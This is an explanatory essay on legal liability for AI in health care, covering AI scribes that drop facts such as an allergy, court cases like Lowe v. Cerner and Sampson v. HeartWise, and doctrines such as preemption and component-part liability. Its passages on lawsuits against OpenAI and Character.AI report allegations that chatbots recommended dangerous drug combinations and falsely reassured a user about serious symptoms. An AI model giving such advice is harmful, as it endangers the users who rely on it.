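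*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment on whether changing the radiologist's routine could reduce the blame. Its 282 participants read a similar case of missed brain bleeding, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The 52.9% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, though the two experiments used different samples.

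Reading every scan twice takes time, which hospitals hope to save with AI. Double reading may also protect the doctor more than the patient, since the patient suffered the same missed bleed in both versions. Bernstein worries that doctors may instead order unnecessary follow-up scans to avoid contradicting the AI.

These experiments measure the first reactions of people who read a short summary. Real jurors listen to days of testimony and argue with one another before they vote. The experiments support the conclusion that disagreeing with a correct AI makes a doctor look worse, but they are weaker evidence of how often doctors would lose in court.

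### The hospital's liability for its staff

A hospital can be liable for a bad note in two ways: through vicarious liability for its staff, and through its own corporate negligence.

Vicarious liability holds one party responsible for another's wrong because of their relationship, such as that of employer and employee. If the hospital employs the doctor who carelessly signed the note, the patient can recover from the hospital without showing that its managers did anything wrong. In *Bing v. Thunig* (1957), New York's highest court rejected the argument that hospitals merely supplied rooms and equipment to independent professionals, observing that modern hospitals do "far more than furnish facilities for treatment."

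Many doctors in American hospitals still work for separate medical groups. A hospital is generally not vicariously liable for an independent doctor, but courts in many states make an exception if the hospital led the patient to believe the doctor was on its staff. A patient who goes to a hospital clinic and sees whichever doctor is on duty could reasonably believe that.

Vicarious liability requires a negligent person or company, and an AI scribe is neither. The integrator is a company, but it is usually an independent contractor, for the same reasons that it is usually not the hospital's agent under HIPAA. If the doctor took reasonable care and the fault lay entirely in the software, the patient would have little chance of holding the hospital vicariously liable. She would need to show that the hospital itself was careless.

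### Corporate negligence

Corporate negligence is a hospital's own failure to take care in selecting, maintaining or supervising its staff, equipment and systems. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Illinois' *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). In November 1960, 18-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg in a college football game, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled and darkened, then went cold and numb. Nurses checked his circulation only a few times a day, and nobody at the hospital called in a specialist. After two weeks he moved to a hospital in St. Louis, where surgeons eventually amputated the leg below the knee.

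The doctor settled for $40,000, and the case went to trial against the hospital alone. The jury set the damages at $150,000, and the court subtracted the doctor's payment, leaving $110,000. On appeal, the hospital argued that only a doctor can practice medicine, so it had no power to direct one. The court upheld the verdict because the jury could reasonably have found that the hospital had too few nurses able to recognize the danger, or that it should have reviewed the doctor's work or required a consultation. The nurses had a duty to tell the hospital authorities if a doctor did not act on their warning.

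The hospital also argued that it had done what other local hospitals did. The court accepted this as relevant evidence but not as a complete defense. It quoted Judge Learned Hand's 1932 opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without working radios, which said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A hospital today could not defend itself merely by showing that few hospitals test their scribes. The same reasoning could eventually count against a hospital that refused to adopt a tool of proven value.

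Courts had cited *Darling* in more than 340 cases by 2005, according to Wiet, a former hospital lawyer. In the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the court adopted corporate liability for hospitals in that state. The National Law Review lists the four duties that follow, and each has a counterpart for AI:

- Safe and adequate facilities and equipment: the hospital tests a scribe before buying it, sets it up properly and installs updates.
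- Competent physicians: the hospital does not keep on a doctor who habitually signs drafts unread.
- Oversight of everyone who practices medicine in the hospital: the hospital samples signed notes and follows up on errors.
- Adequate rules and policies, which the hospital must enforce: it decides which tools staff may use and how they must check the output.

Pennsylvania courts have explained that because the hospital owes these duties directly to the patient, she does not have to prove anyone else's negligence. She could lose against the doctor and still win against the hospital. Under *Thompson*, however, she has to show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem. Complaints from doctors about missing allergies would be strong evidence of that. So might published tests, such as the simulated visits in which Anderson and colleagues found that two of five scribes left out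 an aspirin allergy, since a hospital could have run a similar test in an afternoon.

Some claims against hospitals fall outside malpractice law. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by not updating the software on a surgical microscope. The court let them sue for ordinary negligence because the software handled administrative functions. This can help a patient considerably, because many states cap malpractice damages and some require a medical expert's statement before a malpractice suit can begin.

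### What courts have decided so far

*Ambrose* is one of the decisions that Mello and Guha (2024) discuss in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*. They reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside health care. The medical cases fell into three groups:

| Group | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software that manages care or resources | *Lowe v. Cerner* | A confusing screen misled doctors about what they had scheduled; the claim against the developer survived |
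| Software that clinicians consult for decisions | *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023) | A heart-screening program classified a young man as normal, and he died weeks later; the claim against the physicians could go to trial |
| Software inside medical devices | *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates* | An error in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a fatal dose of morphine; the patient's side sued physicians, a technician and the clinic |

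Mello and Guha's summary reports that patients often struggled, though it does not count who won. Patients had particular trouble when they could show that the software had failed but could not identify the design flaw responsible. They also had trouble proving that a physician should have distrusted a particular output, since a model can work well for one group of patients and badly for another. Courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling on a pump or a scheduling screen may influence later cases about language models.

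*Sampson* is the closest of these to the follow-or-override problem. The young man had a family history of congenital heart defects, and his family argued that the physicians should have questioned the program's answer or reached the right one themselves. The court allowed a trial because a jury could find this argument persuasive, but it did not decide that the physicians were negligent. The negligence claim against the developer failed partly because its license left final decisions to doctors.

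Very few malpractice decisions concern modern AI tools. As of early December 2026, no published American decision appears to have finally settled whether a clinician was negligent in following or overriding a machine-learning system. In November 2026, experts told Bettelheim that there were few established precedents. Richard Anderson, head of The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law, and what to do* (2026).

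Malpractice cases usually take years, so injuries from tools that hospitals adopted in 2024 or 2025 may only now be reaching lawyers. Many cases settle without a published decision, and patients may never learn that software drafted the note that harmed them.

### Whether clinicians take too much of the blame

Critics worry that clinicians will become a "liability sink," absorbing blame for faults in a system they did not build and cannot inspect. Johns Hopkins researchers made this argument in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. In a passage Bettelheim quotes, they wrote that because people see the human operator as controlling the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator." They noted that physicians were consistently viewed as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls this position "no-win" because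 doctors must rely on opaque tools and answer fully for the outcome.

The usual reply is that a doctor's signature means the doctor has checked the note. Colleagues, pharmacists and insurers rely on a signed note as the doctor's own account of the visit, and it would be much less useful to them if the signature meant only that the software had finished. The doctor is also the last person who can catch an error before it enters the chart and, when an AI scribe writes the note, is often the only one who knows what the patient said. If doctors were not responsible for skipping the check, more of them would skip it.

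In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% correct nearly all of the documentation, 16% correct a tenth or less. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. These are the doctors' own reports, so they leave out errors the doctors missed.

Experiments give reason to doubt how much checking can achieve. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. Sánchez's review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.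 *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) suggests that scribe errors stand out less than a clinician's own mistakes, so they may be especially easy to overlook.

The case for holding the doctor responsible is strongest when an AI scribe invents something the doctor would recognize as false, such as an examination that never took place. It is weaker for omissions, which are harder to spot, especially at the end of a day with twenty patients. It is weakest when the doctor has no way to detect the problem. For example, if an integrator switches to a worse backup model without telling the doctor, a doctor who checks as carefully as before may miss more errors.

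Negligence law can take account of a hidden fault in an AI tool, because it requires only reasonable care in the circumstances. The mock-juror studies suggest that jurors may not make the same allowance, at least until they learn how often the tool is wrong. A doctor can present error rates in court only if the hospital or the vendor has measured them and will hand them over.

The hospital has more control than the doctor over most of the conditions that make checking hard. It chooses the tool, decides whether to keep the audio, and sets how many patients the doctor sees per clinic. The American Medical Association has asked for laws protecting physicians who use AI as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*), but patients can already sue hospitals over choices like these in states that recognize corporate negligence. If the woman with the aspirin allergy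 sued only her doctor, the jury might hear little about how the hospital chose the scribe or how much time it gave the doctor to read the note.

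## When a patient can hold the developer or model vendor liable

The pregnant woman could also sue the integrator that sold the scribe, or the model vendor whose model wrote the draft. She might do so because state caps on malpractice damages usually protect only health care providers, and a settlement with the hospital may fall far short of the cost of lifelong care. But neither company dealt with her directly, and both can raise defenses that a doctor cannot.

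### Whether software counts as a product

Strict liability applies only to products, so a developer will often argue that it supplies a service or information. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, defines a product as tangible property, but it can also include things such as electricity that people buy and use in a similar way. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (Black, Iliadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly if it only informs or advises.

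In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product, but it said that software that fails to work as designed might be a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a program for scoring defendants' risk before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. Hospital software that ranks patients by risk looks much like that program.

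A false sentence in a scribe's note resembles the text of the encyclopedia, while a screen that lets doctors sign without confirming allergies is part of how the software works. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The woman would therefore have a stronger claim if she challenged the scribe's missing safeguards rather than the wording of her note.

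If a court calls the scribe a service, the patient cannot claim strict liability but can still sue for negligence. *Lowe v. Cerner*, one of the most important cases on clinical software, went forward on negligence alone in Virginia, which does not recognize strict product liability. The appeals court never decided whether the software was a product, and Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) cites the decision as a sign that the debate is "far from settled."

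### The order screen in *Lowe v. Cerner*

In the Fourth Circuit case *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a surgeon at a Virginia hospital removed 25-year-old Michael Taylor's gallbladder on April 5, 2016. Because he had sleep apnea, she wanted a finger monitor to track his blood oxygen continuously and sound an alarm if it fell. At 4:34 p.m. she entered the order in software made by Cerner, an electronic health records company, and chose "daily" and "once" from its menus. Choosing "once" moved the start to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. because of how Cerner had coded the display, which the hospital could not change.

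Boranian (2022), writing on a blog about defending drug and device makers, points out that the correct time did appear on the next screen. However, that screen listed 30 orders, with this one at the bottom, and showed details for only the first few. The surgeon signed all of them without scrolling down, which the system allowed. Nurses found Taylor's vital signs normal at 5:01 a.m. but missed the check due at about 9:00. At about 10:30 the surgeon found him unresponsive. He suffered brain damage and can no longer walk or bathe on his own.

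Taylor's family settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer. His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, then sued Cerner for $50 million, arguing that it had designed the software negligently and failed to warn its users.

In November 2020 the trial judge granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Lowe's experts relied on usability standards that the judge rejected because they were not part of the federal certification program, which Cerner's software had passed. He also faulted the experts for not ruling out the hospital, the surgeon and the nurses as causes. He attributed most of the defects to the hospital's settings, so Yeary (2020) discussed the ruling as a case about customers who modify a product after buying it.

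Two years later the appeals court reversed the ruling by two votes to one:

- **Standards:** In Virginia a patient can show a design defect by government standards, industry standards or the reasonable expectations of users. Passing the government's test does not defeat a claim based on the other two.
- **Hospital settings:** The misleading display and the option to sign unread orders were Cerner's own work, and Cerner did not argue otherwise on appeal.
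- **Causation:** An injury can have several legal causes. Lowe had to show only that Cerner's negligence was one of them, and Cerner would have to prove that someone else's negligence was the sole cause.
- **Warning:** In 2009 a doctor at another hospital had complained that the software delayed a patient's medication until the next day. A jury could find that Cerner knew of the danger.

Judge Wilkinson dissented. He thought Lowe had sued Cerner only because "it has a deep pocket," and that the surgeon and nurses had caused the injury by ordinary carelessness. Staff had used the software for six years without a similar accident. He also warned that such suits could discourage companies from making tools that improve care.

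The majority's answer on causation would help the woman with the aspirin allergy. Under Virginia law, a later mistake does not release the first wrongdoer from liability if the first wrong led to it. By that reasoning, a doctor who signs a faulty draft does not automatically release the company whose software wrote it.

The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. The judges also did not decide whether the experts' testimony would be admissible at trial. Kaplan and Pallier (2025) reported in *Liability Risk For AI In Medical Devices Demands Greater Care* that the case still had no final judgment more than two years after the appeal. The case does not appear to have reached a jury verdict.

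### Proving that a safer design was possible

Many states require a patient to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the risk. In California, however, once a patient shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978).

Lowe had unusually good evidence on this point. After a hospital complained in 2009, Cerner began showing the start time there in a brighter color. Her surgeon had also used a competitor's software at another medical center without the same trouble.

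The woman with the allergy could also point to competitors, since three of the five scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested recorded the aspirin allergy. The integrator could reply that those products did worse on other facts, since an alternative design has to be safer overall, not only for one patient. The integrator would find it harder to dismiss a specific safeguard, such as software that searches the transcript for allergies and asks the doctor to confirm each one. This software would cost little, and the doctor could clear a false alarm in a few seconds. It would not help if the speech model had failed to transcribe the allergy.

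This argument works for the ordinary software around the model but is harder to apply to the model itself. Nobody can point to the line of code that dropped the allergy, and retraining the model to fix one error may introduce others. Patients in Mello and Guha's review struggled to identify design flaws even in conventional software.

### Whether a warning to the doctor is enough

A developer must also warn of dangers it knows about or should know about, unless they are obvious. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker of medical products meets this duty by warning the clinician. Courts developed the rule for prescription drugs because a drug company cannot advise each patient, while a doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the risk. Most states also apply it to prescription devices, and a scribe developer would ask a court to extend it to software.

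The doctrine would only partly protect the developer. It covers claims about warnings, so the woman could still argue that the design was defective. The warning also has to be adequate, and a doctor learns much less from a warning that drafts may contain errors than from one that the scribe often leaves out key facts. Black and colleagues note that developers face a hard choice, because a detailed list of failures can make a useful tool look worse than it is.

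A developer's warnings may also never reach the doctor if they go to the hospital's purchasing office. In *Lowe*, the Fourth Circuit held that Cerner's duty to warn extended to the surgeon who used the software, as well as to the hospital that bought it. The court left Cerner free to argue at trial that a sophisticated hospital already knew the danger and should have told its own staff.

Even if the warning was poor, the woman has to show that a better one would have changed what happened. If her doctor testifies that she already knew scribes omit things, the integrator will argue that another warning would have made no difference. The woman might answer that a doctor who knew the scribe was especially likely to omit allergies would have checked for them.

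### How a license shaped *Sampson v. HeartWise*

A developer can also use its contract to show that clinical judgment belongs to the doctor. The best-known example is the Supreme Court of Alabama's 2023 decision on the heart-screening program HeartWise, *Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (the opinion is on FindLaw).

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited the Isaac Health clinic in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic ran HeartWise's battery of up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where staff entered them into the company's software. The resulting report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. HeartWise never received the images, and according to one of the doctors, nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. According to his mother,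 a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. On October 5 he collapsed at home and died that day of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a different inherited heart condition.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for fraud and negligence. The trial court ruled for every defendant, and the state supreme court reversed part of that judgment:

| Defendant | Fraud | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Revived: a jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to book the tests | Rejected: she blamed it for the doctors' tasks and gave no evidence that it had failed at its own |
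| Isaac Health, the clinic | Rejected: he saw its sign and brochure only after he had arrived | Revived: the clinic had never asked the trial court to dismiss this claim |
| The two doctors | She made no fraud claim against them | Revived for the same procedural reason |

The court never weighed the evidence that the doctors were careless, although Mello and Guha say the ruling depended on whether a jury could accept the family's argument.

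The opinion rested partly on HeartWise's license, which gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care." Black and colleagues conclude that the license spared the developer any duty over interpretation and diagnosis, and recommend such clauses as a defense. The court also had other grounds. The widow accused HeartWise of misreading tests and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, but interpreting tests and making referrals were the doctors' tasks. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software. However, she had not alleged that it failed at either, or that it designed the program negligently. Her own cardiology expert testified that he was not criticizing the company. He blamed the clinic for putting a man of 29 through a program built for people in their fifties.

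A patient who sues over an AI scribe could avoid the first problem, because drafting the note is the developer's own task and a clause that leaves medical judgment to the doctor does not transfer that task. She would still need an expert willing to testify that the developer did it badly.

### When federal approval blocks the claim

Makers of some medical devices have a defense called preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the federal ones, and a jury's verdict for a patient can count as such a requirement. Whether it does depends mainly on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the device onto the market.

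Under premarket approval, which the FDA uses for the riskiest devices, the maker has to show that the device is safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery, and the Supreme Court held that premarket approval barred his family's state-law claims about its design and label. Under 510(k) clearance, a maker need only show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a pacemaker that had reached the market this way. The Court reported that premarket approval took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours, while 510(k) clearance took about 20.

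| Route to market | Patient's state claims |
|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Mostly barred, unless the maker broke the FDA's own requirements |
| 510(k) clearance | Usually allowed |
| No FDA review, as with ambient scribes | Allowed, since there is no device approval to preempt them |

The great majority of AI devices were cleared through 510(k), so their makers rarely have the preemption defense. Kaplan and Pallier suggest that when a device combines parts that took different regulatory routes, preemption might protect only the parts with premarket approval. They cite *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), in which a federal appeals court analyzed an artificial hip component by component. If a diagnostic device combined an approved algorithm with a separate language model that wrote up the results, a patient might be able to sue over the write-up but not over the algorithm.

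### When the maker of a part is liable

The model vendor has a further defense in the component-part doctrine, which limits when the maker of a part is liable for harm done by the finished product. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the maker is liable if a defect in the part caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, the company that built the product is responsible.

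The chemical company DuPont made the Teflon that a Texas company called Vitek used in jaw implants. The implants broke apart inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. In *Jacobs v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours* (1995), a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon was a sound general-purpose material and Vitek had designed the implants. The patients therefore could not recover damages from the only solvent company in the chain. Judge Wilkinson cited *Jacobs* in his *Lowe* dissent to argue that suits against suppliers stifle innovation.

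A model vendor would compare its model to DuPont's Teflon. The vendor sells one model to thousands of companies, and the integrator writes the instructions, chooses the safeguards and decides how doctors see the draft. The comparison is weakest on whether the model itself is sound. Teflon did what DuPont said it would do, but a speech model that writes sentences nobody spoke has failed at transcription, whatever product contains it. The vendor might answer that such models are known to invent text occasionally and that integrators have to design around this limit. No American court appears to have decided this question for a foundation model inside a clinical tool.

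The vendor's protection also depends on how closely it worked with the integrator. According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, technical advice alone does not amount to substantial participation, but helping to redesign the product around the part can. Applied to a scribe, the rule suggests these results:

| What the model vendor did | Is it likely to be liable for the integrator's design? |
|---|---|
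| Released a model for anyone to download | No |
| Sold access on standard terms, knowing that hospitals would use the product | Probably not |
| Answered the integrator's technical questions | Probably not |
| Adapted the model to write clinical notes and helped design the checks on its output | Quite possibly |
| Built and sold the scribe itself | Yes, because it is then the integrator |

In every row, the vendor can still be liable if its model was itself defective and the patient can trace the error to it.

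### Google's part in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia* is the leading decision on whether an AI supplier can use this defense. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on Google's language models before leaving to start the company.

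Google argued that it had not designed, made or distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to the app, that the underlying model had begun at Google, and that Google had supplied the cloud computing that ran it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's claims against Google proceed. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, integrating the model could have made the app defective, and Google could have substantially participated in that integration. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided the app maker's wrongdoing. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech under the First Amendment.

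The ruling has limited value as precedent because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In January 2026 the families in this and several similar suits agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms, so no court tested the evidence. Google's ties to the app were also far closer than a model vendor's usual relationship with a scribe company. The reasoning would matter more to a vendor that sends its own engineers to help build a hospital product.

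### Suits over ChatGPT's health advice

Two lawsuits filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in 2026 are over health advice that ChatGPT gave directly to users. In May, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family alleges the chatbot recommended mixing Xanax and kratom and suggested he could add Benadryl.

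In July Scott Winters, a pastor from Florida, filed the other suit. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice in first case of its kind* calls it reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, though the Nelson family had made a similar claim two months earlier. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations. Over several months in 2025, ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, drew up a recovery plan and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. On July 13, hours after ChatGPT told him that tenderness in his groin was probably "not something dangerous," he had blood clots in both lungs and nearly died. His doctors said that immobility was the likely cause.

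OpenAI makes both the model and the app, so it cannot claim to be only a component maker. No doctor stood between the company and the user, so the learned intermediary doctrine does not apply. Winters argues that a safer design was possible because ChatGPT already refuses some requests, such as those for copyrighted song lyrics, and could also have stopped giving medical advice in a dangerous situation. The warning he received was a short notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

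OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor. By Winters's own account, ChatGPT advised him to consult a health care provider in October 2024, although he says such advice became rarer, and his relatives urged him to seek care. OpenAI could use these facts to argue that he was partly at fault, and a jury could reduce his damages if it agreed. His lawyers also rely on a California law that bars AI systems from implying they are licensed professionals, but it took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his injury.

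The complaint cites a study of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers tested it on 60 medical cases, each under 16 conditions, and it missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. The study suggests that OpenAI's safeguards were unreliable, but it tested a later product than the one Winters used. Quartz (2026) reports that he has asked the court to suspend ChatGPT Health and award damages.

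As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled in either suit on whether OpenAI can be liable. The complaint describes Microsoft as the exclusive provider of the cloud computers on which OpenAI built and ran the model, but Winters did not sue Microsoft. A cloud host that only runs other companies' software is hard to hold liable because it did not design the model or the app.

### What California's AB 316 changes

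Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot defend itself by asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a version of this defense from Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a customer about fares.

AB 316 covers every company in the scribe chain that developed, modified or used the AI, as well as the hospital and the doctor. If the woman sued in California, neither the integrator nor the doctor could blame an independent decision by the model. But the law does not create a new claim, so she would still have to prove negligence or a defective product, and that it caused her harm. Defendants keep their other defenses and may offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault.

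Although a developer cannot say that the model decided by itself to drop the allergy, it can therefore make much the same argument by claiming that no reasonable company would have foreseen the omission. Published tests have made that claim hard to believe for scribes. It would be more plausible for a rare error that no test had found, which is when a patient would most need help. The integrator can also still point to the doctor's signature, which was always its better defense. American courts had shown little sympathy for the idea that software could take the blame, so AB 316 probably spares patients from having to rebut that defense more often than it changes the outcome of a case.

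### Selling a tool and promising more

Developers' strongest argument is that they sell a tool and cannot see the patient. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders, reads and acts on. The doctor can examine the patient, ask another question or distrust a result that does not fit. If developers had to pay whenever a clinician misused a sound tool, they would be insuring medical care they do not control, and might withdraw useful products.

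The argument applies better to some tools than others. HeartWise had only measurements and never saw the ultrasound. A scribe company has a recording of the visit, in which the woman says she is allergic to aspirin. It also sees how often its software makes the same mistake in thousands of other visits, which her doctor cannot see.

Critics also point to what developers promise. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who develop, install, study or use health care AI in the United States. Companies advertise "agentic" systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, but nearly every participant said current systems need human oversight. One called them "0% autonomous." The researchers argue that developers can describe their systems as mere tools, while the organizations that install them can point to marketing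 that promised autonomy. Clinicians remain liable in either case. The researchers suggest at least requiring vendors to disclose what a system can do alongside what their marketing claims. The sample was small and included few practicing clinicians, so the study is better evidence of how people in the field talk about responsibility than of how courts assign it.

The fraud claim that HeartWise still had to face in *Sampson* rested on its website, which shows that marketing can matter in court. Most hospital patients, however, never see a scribe company's advertising. The hospital reads it and buys the product, so the hospital is better placed to complain that the promises were false.

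Marketing can still support a claim by a patient who has not read it. If the integrator tells hospitals that doctors can sign its notes after a quick glance, it can hardly argue that a quick glance was unforeseeable misuse. People who consult a chatbot directly can also claim that they relied on its marketing. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health as a way to feel "informed, prepared and confident" about one's health, according to Fox News, but has also said that the service is meant to support medical care, not replace it. A jury in such a case would have to decide which message a worried user was likely to act on.

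## Who must monitor the tool, report failures and keep the records

To win against the integrator or the model vendor, the woman with the aspirin allergy has to show which step lost the information about her allergy. Each step leaves a record, but the records are spread across several companies, most of which can delete their copies within weeks.

### Finding the step that failed

An expert could find the fault by comparing each record with the one before it. If the woman mentions her allergy in the audio but it is missing from the transcript, the speech model failed. If the allergy is in the transcript but not in the draft, the language model dropped it, perhaps because the integrator had instructed it to write a short note. If it is in the draft but not in the signed note, either the doctor deleted it or the connector failed to copy it, and the log of edits should show which.

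| Record | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Integrator, on its cloud host | Varies; some products never store it, and Sharp's vendor allegedly kept it for about a month |
| Prompt (the transcript and instructions sent to the model) | Integrator; sometimes the model vendor | Integrator's choice; at the vendor, from nothing to about 30 days |
| Retrieved documents | Integrator or record-system company | Varies; a saved link may later open a newer version |
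| Model version and settings | Integrator and model vendor | No set period |
| Draft | Integrator or record-system company | Depends on the contract |
| Edits | Hospital, in the record system's log | Hospital's policy |
| Signed note | Hospital | At least five years under Medicare's rules, and longer in many states |

Retrieved documents are material that some tools look up and add to the prompt, such as a treatment guideline or an old chart entry. If an old entry wrongly said that the woman had no allergies, the model may have copied it accurately. Only the signed note has a federal minimum retention period, set by Medicare's conditions for hospitals. No federal rule appears to set one for a scribe's recordings and drafts.

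The model version matters because vendors replace their models, and the one that wrote the note may be gone by the time an expert examines the case. If it is still available, the expert can rerun it on the same prompt, but language models usually vary their answers, so the rerun may not reproduce the note. If 30 of 100 reruns omit the allergy, the expert has shown that the model often makes this mistake, but only the original draft can prove that the model made it in this case.

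### Privacy against evidence

Zero data retention protects a patient's transcript from theft, but it also destroys evidence she may need if she is injured. If the woman's second doctor prescribes aspirin six weeks after the visit, even a 30-day log will have expired before she takes the first tablet.

American courts require a company that expects a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence. If it doesn't, a court can penalize it, for example by telling the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavorable to the company. Routine deletion before anyone foresaw a claim generally breaks no rule, so a vendor can usually erase everything after a month without penalty.

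Hospitals and vendors may also prefer to delete recordings because the audio can prove them wrong. But if the woman never mentioned her allergy, the audio would be the doctor's best defense. Without it, a jury would have to choose between two people's memories of the conversation.

Zero data retention binds only the model vendor, so its conflict with record-keeping is limited. The integrator wrote the prompt and received the draft, so it can keep both or pass them to the hospital. The vendor's copy would mainly help if the vendor and the integrator disagreed about what one had sent the other. Records of the model version and settings contain nothing about the patient, so keeping them does not affect the patient's privacy.

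It is harder to decide how long to keep the audio. A hospital could hold the only copy, encrypted, until the deadline for a malpractice suit has passed, which is often two or three years and longer for children. It would then have to guard a large collection of intimate recordings, and patients who agreed to a scribe may not have agreed to have their recordings kept that long. Keeping audio for a few months would cover errors that surface quickly, such as this one, but not a missed symptom that turns out to matter two years later.

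### A transcription error that reaches a sepsis model

Records help only if somebody suspects a fault. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented case in which nobody has reason to look where the fault is. A hospital uses one company's software to transcribe visits and dictation into its electronic health record. It is also testing another company's model, which uses the record to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

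The transcription company updates its model. Accuracy improves overall, but the new version is worse at recognizing a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter the record, and the sepsis model underestimates the risk for some patients. Doctors respond more slowly to dangerous cases, and several hospitals decline to renew the sepsis company's contract.

| Party | What it may notice | What it can do | Whom it can press for a repair |
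|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription company | Better average accuracy | Restore the old version or fix the new one | Nobody; the repair is its own job |
| Record-system company | Changes in both tools, if it looks for them | Log versions and test updates | Both companies, if they rely on its platform |
| Sepsis company | Worse predictions and lost customers | Ignore dictated notes or make its model sturdier | Nobody by contract |
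| Hospital | Missed cases of sepsis, without the cause | Switch off either tool | Both companies, as their customer |
| Patient | Her own illness | Ask questions or sue | Nobody by contract |

The sepsis company has the strongest reason to want a repair, but it has no contract with the transcription company and may not know it exists. Suing would also be difficult, because many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties that have no contract with each other. The hospital can make demands of both companies, but it may blame the wrong one. If it replaces the sepsis model, the new model will receive the same faulty notes.

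Hopkins and colleagues then ask how the outcome would change if the companies merged. A single owner of the whole chain could trace and fix the error more easily, but it would have little reason to admit fault. If one company sold both models and another ran the record system, the record company could watch for harmful updates, but the hospital might have to drop the whole bundle to get rid of one faulty part. If the companies stay separate, the hospital can switch freely, but the companies may not know about one another.

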